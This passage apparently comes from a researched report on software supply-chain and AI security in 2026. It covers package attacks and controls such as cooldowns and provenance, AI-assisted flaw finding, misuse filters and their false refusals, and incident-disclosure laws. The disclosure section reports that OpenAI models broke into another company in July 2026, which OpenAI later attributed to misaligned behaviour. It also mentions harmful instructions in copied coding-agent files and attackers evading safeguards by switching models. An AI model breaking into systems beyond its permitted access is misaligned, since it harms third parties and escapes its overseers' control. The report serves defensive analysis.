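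If the ten suppliers fail independently, the chance that all of them are down on a given day is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$, so this will practically never happen. If all ten operators share one supplier, the chance that they all lose service on a given day is 1%, or three to four days a year.

In a common case in between, the ten suppliers are separate companies but rent computers from the same cloud provider. Suppose the cloud provider is down on 0.2% of days and takes all ten suppliers down with it, while their other failures remain independent. Each supplier is still down on 1% of days in total.

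| Arrangement | Expected loss per day | Chance that at least one operator is down | Chance that all ten are down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | $100,000 | 9.6% | $10^{-20}$ |
| Ten suppliers on one cloud | $100,000 | 7.9% | About 0.2% |
| One shared supplier | $100,000 | 1% | 1% |

When operators share a supplier, failures happen on far fewer days, but all the operators fail together. The harm on such a day would probably be more than ten times that of a single failure, because operators normally cover for one another. For example, a hospital that loses its systems can send patients to another hospital, but not if that hospital's systems are also down.

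Sharing a supplier can still be sensible. A large company may afford better security and more spare equipment than ten small ones. If the shared supplier were down only half as often, the expected loss would fall to $50,000 a day, though all ten operators would still be down together on 0.5% of days. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a simultaneous failure is than separate ones, and the operators have little reason to count harm to the rest of society.

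Cloud outages illustrate the middle row of the table. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted the services of several UK banks and the AI search company Perplexity on the same day. A customer of both would have had no obvious reason to expect them to fail together.

A second supplier helps only if it does not depend on the same cloud as the first and the operator has tested the switch. Testing matters because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. A manual fallback does not depend on any of the suppliers. Neither gives much protection against a shared model that gets worse without any obvious sign, as GPT-4 did at recognising prime numbers.

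### Financial rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and UK have powers to address this kind of concentration. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, any outside company that provides these firms with digital services, such as cloud computing, software or data analytics, counts as a technology supplier. An AI developer that sells a bank access to its models would seem to qualify, but only suppliers that the regulators designate as critical come under direct EU oversight.

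The designation process starts with registers in which financial firms record their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets collect these registers. The authorities use them to identify the suppliers behind firms' critical or important functions. They then notify each supplier they consider critical, which can object before the final decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025).

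Each designated supplier gets a lead overseer from one of the three authorities. The authorities can examine how it manages risk, reports incidents, uses subcontractors and protects its systems. Suppliers can also face direct audits and possibly on-site inspections, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The authorities planned to start this work in 2026 with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two supervisors for each of the 19 suppliers designated in November 2025, several of which are among the world's largest technology companies. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their dependence on suppliers.

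In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then make rules for the services that the supplier provides to financial firms. At the start of 2026, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

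Two frontier model developers, Google and Microsoft, are on the EU's list of critical ICT third-party providers through their cloud businesses. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of the designated suppliers, including Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* says the list includes data centre operators, telecommunications providers and specialist financial technology firms, and does not mention companies that mainly develop AI models.

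A developer could become critical to finance before that is obvious from the registers. Many customers use a developer's models through a cloud company or business software, so the bank's contract is with another company. The authorities' power to examine subcontracting should help them trace these links. A developer can also apply for designation, but it would then face audits that its competitors don't.

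## How well controls on dependencies and releases work

Fixing dependency versions and waiting a day before installing new releases would each have kept out the malicious packages in all four of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack. Controls based on how maintainers publish would each have stopped only one attack. The table is based on the assumptions that people had already turned on each control and that the attackers would not have changed their methods in response.

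| Control | LiteLLM, March (stolen token) | Axios (hijacked account) | TanStack (hijacked pipeline) | LiteLLM, October (hijacked pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-day wait | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing releases with weaker provenance than earlier ones | No | Yes | No | No |
| Refusing uploads made with long-lived tokens | Yes | No | No | No |

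Separate signing systems and component lists would not have kept these packages out, but they can limit the damage or speed up the clean-up.

### Fixed versions

A project can specify an exact version of each dependency, so its tools keep installing that version even after newer ones come out. Many projects accept a range of versions instead. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) shows which ranges exposed projects to the malicious Axios 1.14.1. Projects that accepted any later 1.x version could have installed it, while those that accepted only small fixes to version 1.13 could not.

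A version number gives less protection than a hash, because someone may be able to change the files behind the number. PyPI therefore recommends lock files, which record a hash of every package. The command `pip freeze`, a common shortcut, records only names and versions. Until July 2026, an attacker with a stolen token could also have added a malicious file to a years-old PyPI release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, though it knew of no attacker who had added files this way (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026).

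Tags on GitHub are easier to change. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* reports that on 24 June 2026, attackers rewrote the tags of codfish/semantic-release-action, a widely used tool for publishing software. Workflows that named the tool by its tag, as OpenAI's signing workflow did with another tool, would have switched to the code the attackers chose, while those that named a commit hash would have kept the old code.

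Pinning dependency versions only postpones the risk, since every project has to update eventually. If a project updates during an attack, its lock file pins the malicious version.

### Waiting periods

Many package tools can ignore any release younger than a set age. The idea began as a way to avoid broken updates. The update tool Renovate added a delay in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

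A 24-hour wait before installing new releases would have far outlasted several malicious releases in 2026. The malicious LiteLLM and Axios releases were online for about three hours at most, and the infected version of Telnyx for 3 hours and 42 minutes. An outside researcher spotted the TanStack malware within 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*.

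Older attacks show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40.

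Those attacks are unusually well documented, so people may also have noticed them unusually quickly. In a broader set of 4,229 malicious npm versions, 76% had a public advisory within a day and 83% within a week. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed a package, so a wait would probably have kept out a larger share than these figures.

Critics call waiting periods "security theater" because attackers can wait too, according to Socket. Malware that does nothing for a week, for example, would defeat a short wait if people found malware only by noticing its effects. But researchers can also find it by scanning the code of new releases.

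The March attack on LiteLLM shows why that scanning matters. People discovered the attack because the malware crashed early users' computers. If everyone had waited a day before installing the release, discovery on the first day would have depended on whoever was scanning new packages. The registry also has to act on what scanners find. PyPI took 72 minutes after the first report to quarantine LiteLLM, and almost two hours for Telnyx.

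### The cost of waiting for security fixes

A wait also delays urgent security fixes, which leaves known flaws open for longer. A simple formula puts the two risks side by side. If a company waits $w$ days before installing new releases, its expected yearly loss is roughly

$$R(w) = m\,s(w)\,L + v\,e\,w\,L$$

where $m$ is the number of malicious releases a year that would reach the company if it never waited, $s(w)$ is the share of them still undetected after $w$ days, $v$ is the number of urgent fixes it needs each year, $e$ is the chance per day of delay that attackers exploit an unfixed flaw, and $L$ is the cost of a break-in.

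As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that $m$ is 0.2 (one malicious release every five years), $v$ is 10, $e$ is 0.1% and $L$ is $1 million. The values of $s(w)$ come from data in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, in which 5 of the 41 malicious releases would have got past a one-day wait and 1 would have got past a seven-day wait.

| Wait | Loss from malicious releases | Loss from delayed fixes | Total | Total if 90% of urgent fixes skip the wait |
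|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 day | $24,000 | $10,000 | $34,000 | $25,000 |
| 7 days | $5,000 | $70,000 | $75,000 | $12,000 |

With these figures, one day is the best of the three choices if every fix has to wait, but seven days is better if most urgent fixes can skip the wait. Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot, two tools for updating dependencies, both let security updates skip the wait by default. This exception only works for fixes that somebody has identified as security updates, so a company also needs to scan its software for known flaws.

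AI may make delaying updates riskier. In the example, a one-day wait with no exceptions would do more harm than good if the daily chance of exploitation rose above about 1.8%. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn Firefox fixes into working exploits, which suggests that this chance is rising, at least for popular software.

### How many projects wait

Few projects used waiting periods before the spring of 2026. GitHub added the option to Dependabot in July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot (about 9%) had turned it on by the end of April 2026. The monthly increases were largest in March and April, around the time of the LiteLLM and Axios attacks.

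Of the settings with a general delay, 64% set it to seven days. Fewer than a tenth used the separate delays that Dependabot offers for large and small updates. Of the 75 projects that turned the option on purely for security, 43 did so after an automated checking tool warned them. No project had dropped it completely by the end of the study.

These results suggest that defaults and automatic warnings matter more than fine controls. Other tools have since added waiting periods for new releases to their default or recommended settings. Nesbitt (2026) reported in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* that Renovate had made a three-day wait for npm packages part of its recommended settings. The JavaScript installer pnpm now waits one day by default, but still installs a newer release if no older one meets the project's requirements. Users who want a strict limit have to set the wait themselves.

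### What OpenAI's two infected devices can prove

OpenAI's experience is a rough test of these controls. The company was still rolling out a minimum age for new packages and software that checks their provenance when the TanStack worm infected two devices that lacked the new settings.

How strongly this suggests that the settings work depends on how many devices already had them, which OpenAI does not say. Suppose the settings made no difference. If 90% of devices had them, the chance that both infections would hit devices without them is $0.1^2$, or 1%. If only 10% had them, the chance is $0.9^2$, or 81%, and the outcome would be almost no evidence that the settings work. Even the 1% figure assumes that employees with and without the settings were equally likely to install TanStack packages. A phased rollout rarely ensures that, because companies tend to start with particular teams.

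The way a minimum package age works is better evidence that it is effective. A tool that refuses packages less than a day old cannot install one that is a few hours old, so OpenAI's claim that the new settings would have prevented the download is credible. Of those settings, the minimum age is probably the one that would have blocked it, since TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance.

This case shows that a simple control can take a long time to reach every device, even at a company that has just had a serious scare. A single case cannot show how often employees would have switched the setting off to get an urgent update, or how well the setting would work against malware that stays hidden for weeks.

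### Provenance attestations

Few packages have attestations. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found them for the latest release of 2.0–6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. They are more common among popular packages. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly released npm packages, 51.4% of the popular ones had signed provenance, compared with 25.9% of those drawn at random.

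There is less evidence on how often people check provenance. Since November 2025, pnpm users have been able to refuse any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with this rule turned on. That count excludes private projects, but it is still small compared with the roughly 174,000 npm packages that depend on Axios alone.

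The rule would have blocked both malicious Axios releases, because the attackers published them by hand and earlier releases had come from the project's approved pipeline. Across the 12 reconstructed attacks, it would have blocked 17 of the 41 malicious releases. The rule cannot protect packages that never had provenance, and in a larger count, only 17.5% of attacked packages had it. That estimate is uncertain (95% interval 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages.

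Santos-Grueiro concluded that attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 releases past the rule by adding evidence. In 13 of those cases, provenance from their own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks whether evidence exists but not whether it names the right project. The rule also does not catch another 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own approved pipelines.

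The rule also blocks some genuine releases. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 16 failed. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of those failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for people using an older version. Over a third of the repositories that use the rule have exceptions to it, and 290 exempt whole packages. Exempting all of Axios, for example, would have let in the attackers' version 0.30.4.

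### Rebuilding packages from source

Rebuilding a package from its public source code and comparing the result with the published package is a stronger check. It could expose an attack like the one on TanStack, where the packages contained code that was not in the source.

Solarin and colleagues used an automated process to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compare the results with the published versions, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. The packages came from npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. Among packages without attestations, they could complete a rebuild for only about half of those on npm and PyPI. Of the completed rebuilds, 53% matched on npm and 65% on PyPI. Multiplied together, these rates mean that such a check would confirm about 27% of npm packages without attestations and 32% of those on PyPI. Both shares would be lower if they included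 packages with no link to public source code.

Most of the investigated mismatches between published packages and their rebuilt copies had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. A company that blocked every package it could not reproduce would block most of what it uses. Packages with attestations could be reproduced more often, mainly because their maintainers had better build practices. The information in the attestation itself raised the success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

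### Short-lived credentials

Trusted publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after the March attack, replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived credentials. Santos-Grueiro found that refusing uploads made with long-lived tokens would have blocked 20 of the 41 malicious releases, but none of the other 21, which attackers published from hijacked accounts.

Adopting trusted publishing does not disable older ways of publishing a package. Axios already used trusted publishing for its main version but still had a long-lived token for its older one, according to Tafani-Dereeper. The attackers bypassed both by publishing from the maintainer's account. Npm and the Rust registry crates.io now let projects refuse all tokens.

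The TanStack attackers' code ran inside the project's release workflow and obtained a fresh credential there, so they did not need to steal a lasting one. The workflow's publishing step never ran because some tests had failed, but the attackers still published the malicious packages, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm supply chain attack that hit 170 packages* (2026). Appwrite points out that any code running in a job with permission to request these credentials can publish.

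Projects can reduce this risk by giving that permission only to a small, separate job and requiring a person to approve each release. Npm's new staged publishing adds an approval step that requires a second form of identification. Approval doesn't help if attackers can give it themselves, as they did at LiteLLM in October with a second engineer's token.

Npm's trusted publishing had a flaw because it identified an approved GitHub repository by its name, which can pass to a new owner, instead of its permanent ID. The security company Bloom Security found that this left more than 1,500 packages open to attack, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). Attackers could have used the flaw without stealing any credentials,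 so cancelling old tokens would not have stopped them.

### Separate signing systems

A company can build its software on one system and sign it on another that holds the signing certificate and never runs outside packages. If OpenAI had done this, the malicious Axios release would still have run, but OpenAI would not have had to replace its certificate. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI also had to replace certificates that it kept in code repositories, and keeping them only on a separate signing system would have avoided that.

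A separate signing system protects the certificate but not necessarily the software. If malware alters an app while the company is building it, the system will sign the altered app unless something checks it first. That check could be an independent rebuild, which is more practical for a company's own software because the company knows exactly which tools and settings it used.

Extra checks slow releases down, so companies are tempted to relax them, as LiteLLM did in the week of the October attack.

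### Component lists

A software bill of materials is mainly useful after an attack, when a company needs to know quickly whether it used the affected package, and it does not block anything. In March, people who had never chosen LiteLLM but had received it through another tool could have used one to find out that they had it.

These lists usually describe finished software, so they would not show that a programmer had briefly installed an infected package on a laptop. To detect this, a company needs records of what each machine installed and when. The lists may also be hard to act on, since Solarin and colleagues found that 15–42% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid link to their source code.

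Component lists for AI also need to cover models, training data and the files that instruct coding agents. Programmers often copy those files from one project to another without recording where they came from. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found that about 10% of such files were exact copies of files in unrelated projects. If a popular file contained a harmful instruction, most of the people who had copied it would have no way to find out. Madatha proposes a list that records a hash of each file, but has tested it only on problems planted for the test.

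### Signed model files

If an attacker hijacks a developer's account on a model hub and replaces the weights, a signature can expose the change, as long as the developer kept the signing key elsewhere. None of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM, Axios or TanStack replaced a model file, so they did not test this control.

Users also have to know whose signature to expect, which has been difficult with ordinary packages. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that warns users when a package's signing identity changes. It flagged 125 of 165 packages, largely because the certificates also named the code's branch or tag, which often changes between releases. When the rule ignored the branch or tag, it flagged only 23. Model signing that uses the same kind of certificate will need a similar adjustment, or users will learn to ignore the warnings.

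## How well AI-assisted defence and restricted access work

AI models now find flaws in software much faster than people fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and the projects' maintainers had fixed 629. AI can also write proofs that software is free of certain kinds of flaw, but so far these apply only under narrow conditions. Restricting access to the strongest models probably slows attackers, but there is little evidence of how much.

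### Finding flaws with AI

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. The seven teams' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 37% of the planted flaws.

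The organisers had planted the flaws, so they knew how many the systems missed, which nobody can know for ordinary software. DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important programs, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 flaws in those programs by March 2026.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

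CSIS, an American think tank, reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that OpenAI's counterpart, GPT-5.5-Cyber, found similar flaws. Leading US developers at first offered such models only to trusted companies and the government.

| Search | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| DARPA final, other flaws | 18 | – | 11 patches supplied |
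| Glasswing partners, by 22 May 2026 | Over 10,000 serious flaws | – | – |
| Mozilla, for Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, by 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,009 | 629 |

The partners' and Mozilla's figures come from Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The figures for Anthropic's own scans come from its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The 37,966 are only candidates, meaning possible flaws that a Claude model flagged. Outside security companies had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. "Fixed" means that a maintainer has released a fix, which users may not have installed yet.

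### Why fixing takes longer

A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, check whether someone has already reported it, and decide whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. The maintainer then needs a fix that doesn't break anything else. AI can help write the fix, and the systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. But someone who knows the project still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

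Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably excludes unpatched flaws, since only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then had been fixed.

Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are also waiting to be reported to maintainers because it and its partners lack the capacity. It had sent 5,087 reports by November, but 3,225 of those had skipped the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted them sooner.

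*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard listed 421 fixes about five months after Glasswing began. By 2 November the count had risen to 629, an increase of roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The real backlog may be smaller, because some reports are wrong and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

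Companies can patch their own code much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This suggests that people's time is the main limit on patching open-source software. Anthropic now plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

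The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding and reveals the details later, so outsiders can then confirm that it hasn't changed its account, but a hash can't show that a flaw is serious.

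Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside companies disagreed with Claude less often. As of May, they and Anthropic had confirmed as serious 62% of the flaws they checked from Mythos Preview's list of serious ones. These results support a discount of a third to a half on any count of serious flaws that relies on the model's own ratings.

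Garrity also doubted the high confirmation rate, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five findings, and only one was a real vulnerability. That sample is tiny, but the official rate is generous, since it counts real bugs that a maintainer may never fix because attackers can't normally reach them.

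### Proofs that software cannot crash

A search for flaws can't show that none remain, however many it finds. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaw because it proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 20 person-years.

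In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published work in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a theorem stating that the program finishes normally, without misusing memory or failing its own checks, for any input under 64 MB.

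Claude wrote no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A separate program checked the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs under 64 MB, far too many to test one by one.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests rarely try. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version, so the proof doesn't cover the version people were already using.

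Each proof also covers only what its test does. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026) illustrates this with an invented library that lets programs read data in pieces. The library's test reads only once, and a proof that this never fails would be correct. But the library checks each request against the total size of the data instead of the amount left, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data would read 16 bytes past the end.

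Lim and colleagues want proofs to cover every permitted sequence of calls to a library. Such proofs are harder to produce because a program can make any number of calls, and each one can affect the next. The team has published suitable tests for 29 libraries as a challenge to others.

The October proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers use x86 chips, and most phones use Arm. Other groups soon went beyond RISC-V. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux.

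Google DeepMind's AI agents went beyond ruling out crashes and proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for Arm processors (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, November 2026). One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

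Mistakes can also exist in software that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified compression program that revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software the program runs on.

Software that never crashes can still be insecure. One flaw listed on Anthropic's dashboard let people bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator permissions. Automated tools rarely detect such logic bugs, because the program keeps running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to look for these bugs, and the simplest worked best. Proving that software never crashes would also do little to protect against a malicious package, because code that steals passwords can run without errors.

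### Whether restrictions stop attackers or move them

Anthropic's most capable models have filters that block clearly harmful requests, such as those for help with ransomware, as they arrive. The company also bans accounts and shares technical traces of attacks with governments and other companies, according to Guru and colleagues. Security workers whose requests resemble an attacker's can apply for verified access with fewer blocks. The verified-access programme has had three tiers since October 2026, and Glasswing members are moving into one of them.

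The number of banned accounts doesn't measure how many attackers gave up, because a banned user can open another account, buy a stolen API key or switch to another company's model. Counting those who gave up would require following the same people across several companies' models and the open-weight models the attackers run themselves.

Individual cases suggest that many attackers find other ways to use AI models. Z.ai switched to another developer's model, the French-speaking hacktivist kept switching stolen keys, and UNC6508 ran its own model.

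Attackers who switch to another model after being blocked can still lose some capability. All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used models less capable than Fable and Mythos. If safeguards on the stronger models were the reason, they limited what the attackers could do but did not stop them. For illustration, suppose 80% of blocked attackers switch to a model that is 75% as useful to them. Blocked attackers as a group then keep $0.8 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ of the help they would have had, so the block removes 40%.

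The benefit of restricting access lasts only about six months, until open-weight models catch up. It also depends on keeping outsiders from using the restricted model, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview. Sharing information between companies makes it harder for a banned attacker to start again elsewhere.

### What false refusals cost defenders

Filters have trouble telling attackers from defenders because both may ask for the same thing. For example, a defender may need a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it acknowledged that its planned safeguards would affect some legitimate security work, but it gave no estimate of how much.

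Even an accurate filter can block more defenders than attackers. If 1,000 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, a filter that blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest would stop 950 malicious requests and 1,980 legitimate ones. About two-thirds of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

Verified access reduces this problem for people who qualify and have time to apply. A large bank's security team can probably do both more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small software library in their spare time. If such volunteers can't use strong models, attackers may find the flaws in their software first, which was Woodward's concern about restricting access.

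### Who benefits more

Anthropic wants Glasswing to give defenders "a durable advantage". It argues that companies can scan their own code before releasing it, while attackers have to wait for the finished product. The opposing argument is that fixes reach old and neglected systems slowly, and that an attacker needs only one way in. CSIS expects AI to help defenders only if they also speed up checking and patching.

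Mozilla's 271 fixes support the first argument, as do the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg that people and conventional tools had missed for years. But other people often find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that attackers could also find a flaw while it waits in a queue.

A public fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The NCSC said in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and attackers exploited one LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours. Users' protection then depends on how soon they install the fix. The table uses invented but plausible installation times and assumes that attackers need 36 hours.

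| System | Time until the fix is installed | Time open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 1 day | None |
| Company server with monthly updates | Up to 30 days | Up to 28.5 days |
| Factory equipment with yearly updates | Up to 365 days | Up to 363.5 days |
| Device whose maker has stopped supporting it | Never | Until someone replaces it |

The argument that an attacker needs only one way in is also partly right. If each of a company's 200 internet-facing systems independently has a 1% chance of missing an important fix, the chance that at least one is missing a fix is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Cutting each system's chance to 0.1% lowers the overall chance to about 18%. Patching most systems is therefore not enough, though an attacker who gets into one still has to reach something valuable without being caught.

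Evidence so far suggests that defenders have the advantage where a software maker can write a fix and deliver it automatically, and that attackers have it where many owners have to install the fix themselves. By November 2026, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but new code will keep adding flaws. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it writes.

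Owners who can't update their systems quickly need protection that doesn't depend on a patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login step and detailed logs. An owner can also take an old device off the internet, which protects it from remote attackers even if its flaws never get fixed.

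## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

Frontier AI developers must report some breaches and some harm done by their models, usually to a government office rather than the public. Deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days. California's law for these developers covers very few incidents. According to a state official, it did not require OpenAI to report that its models had broken into another company in July 2026.

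### Four kinds of disclosure

General cybersecurity laws can require a developer to report a breach of its own systems if the breach is serious enough. Listed companies must also tell investors about material breaches.

When a model causes harm that nobody intended, AI laws can require a report, but mostly for severe harm such as deaths.

Developers have no general duty to report customers who use their models for attacks. Anthropic's and Google's reports on misuse are voluntary. California's AI law would cover such an attack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. The operators of GTG-1002 approved each attack, so the law would probably not have covered their campaign, whatever the damage.

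Telling another company about a flaw in its software is also mostly voluntary. One exception starts in December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that find a flaw in a component of their own product to tell the component's maintainer.

One event can belong to several of these categories. OpenAI first understood the July incident mainly as a security issue, and later as a result of misaligned behaviour by its models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The category matters because different laws apply to each.

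### Who must report what

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same definition | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that it happened |
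| EU AI Act | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Same, sorted by type of harm | EU AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | National response team and ENISA | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
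| EU NIS2 directive | Significant incident at a company in a covered sector | National response team or regulator | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The public, through a filing | 4 business days after the company decides it is material |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Both also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed that state's act in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes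 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send both states, normally every three months, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Incident reports and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2028, New York's office will give state leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents.

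Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories send updates after their first report of an incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) gives the schedule as every four weeks until the incident is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products such as desktop and phone apps. It requires a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for an incident. NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, banking and cloud computing but does not list AI developers, so whether it applies to a developer depends on what other services the developer runs.

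The securities rules apply to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. A company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". It can postpone disclosing a material incident only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

### Stolen model weights

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

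- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means the thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
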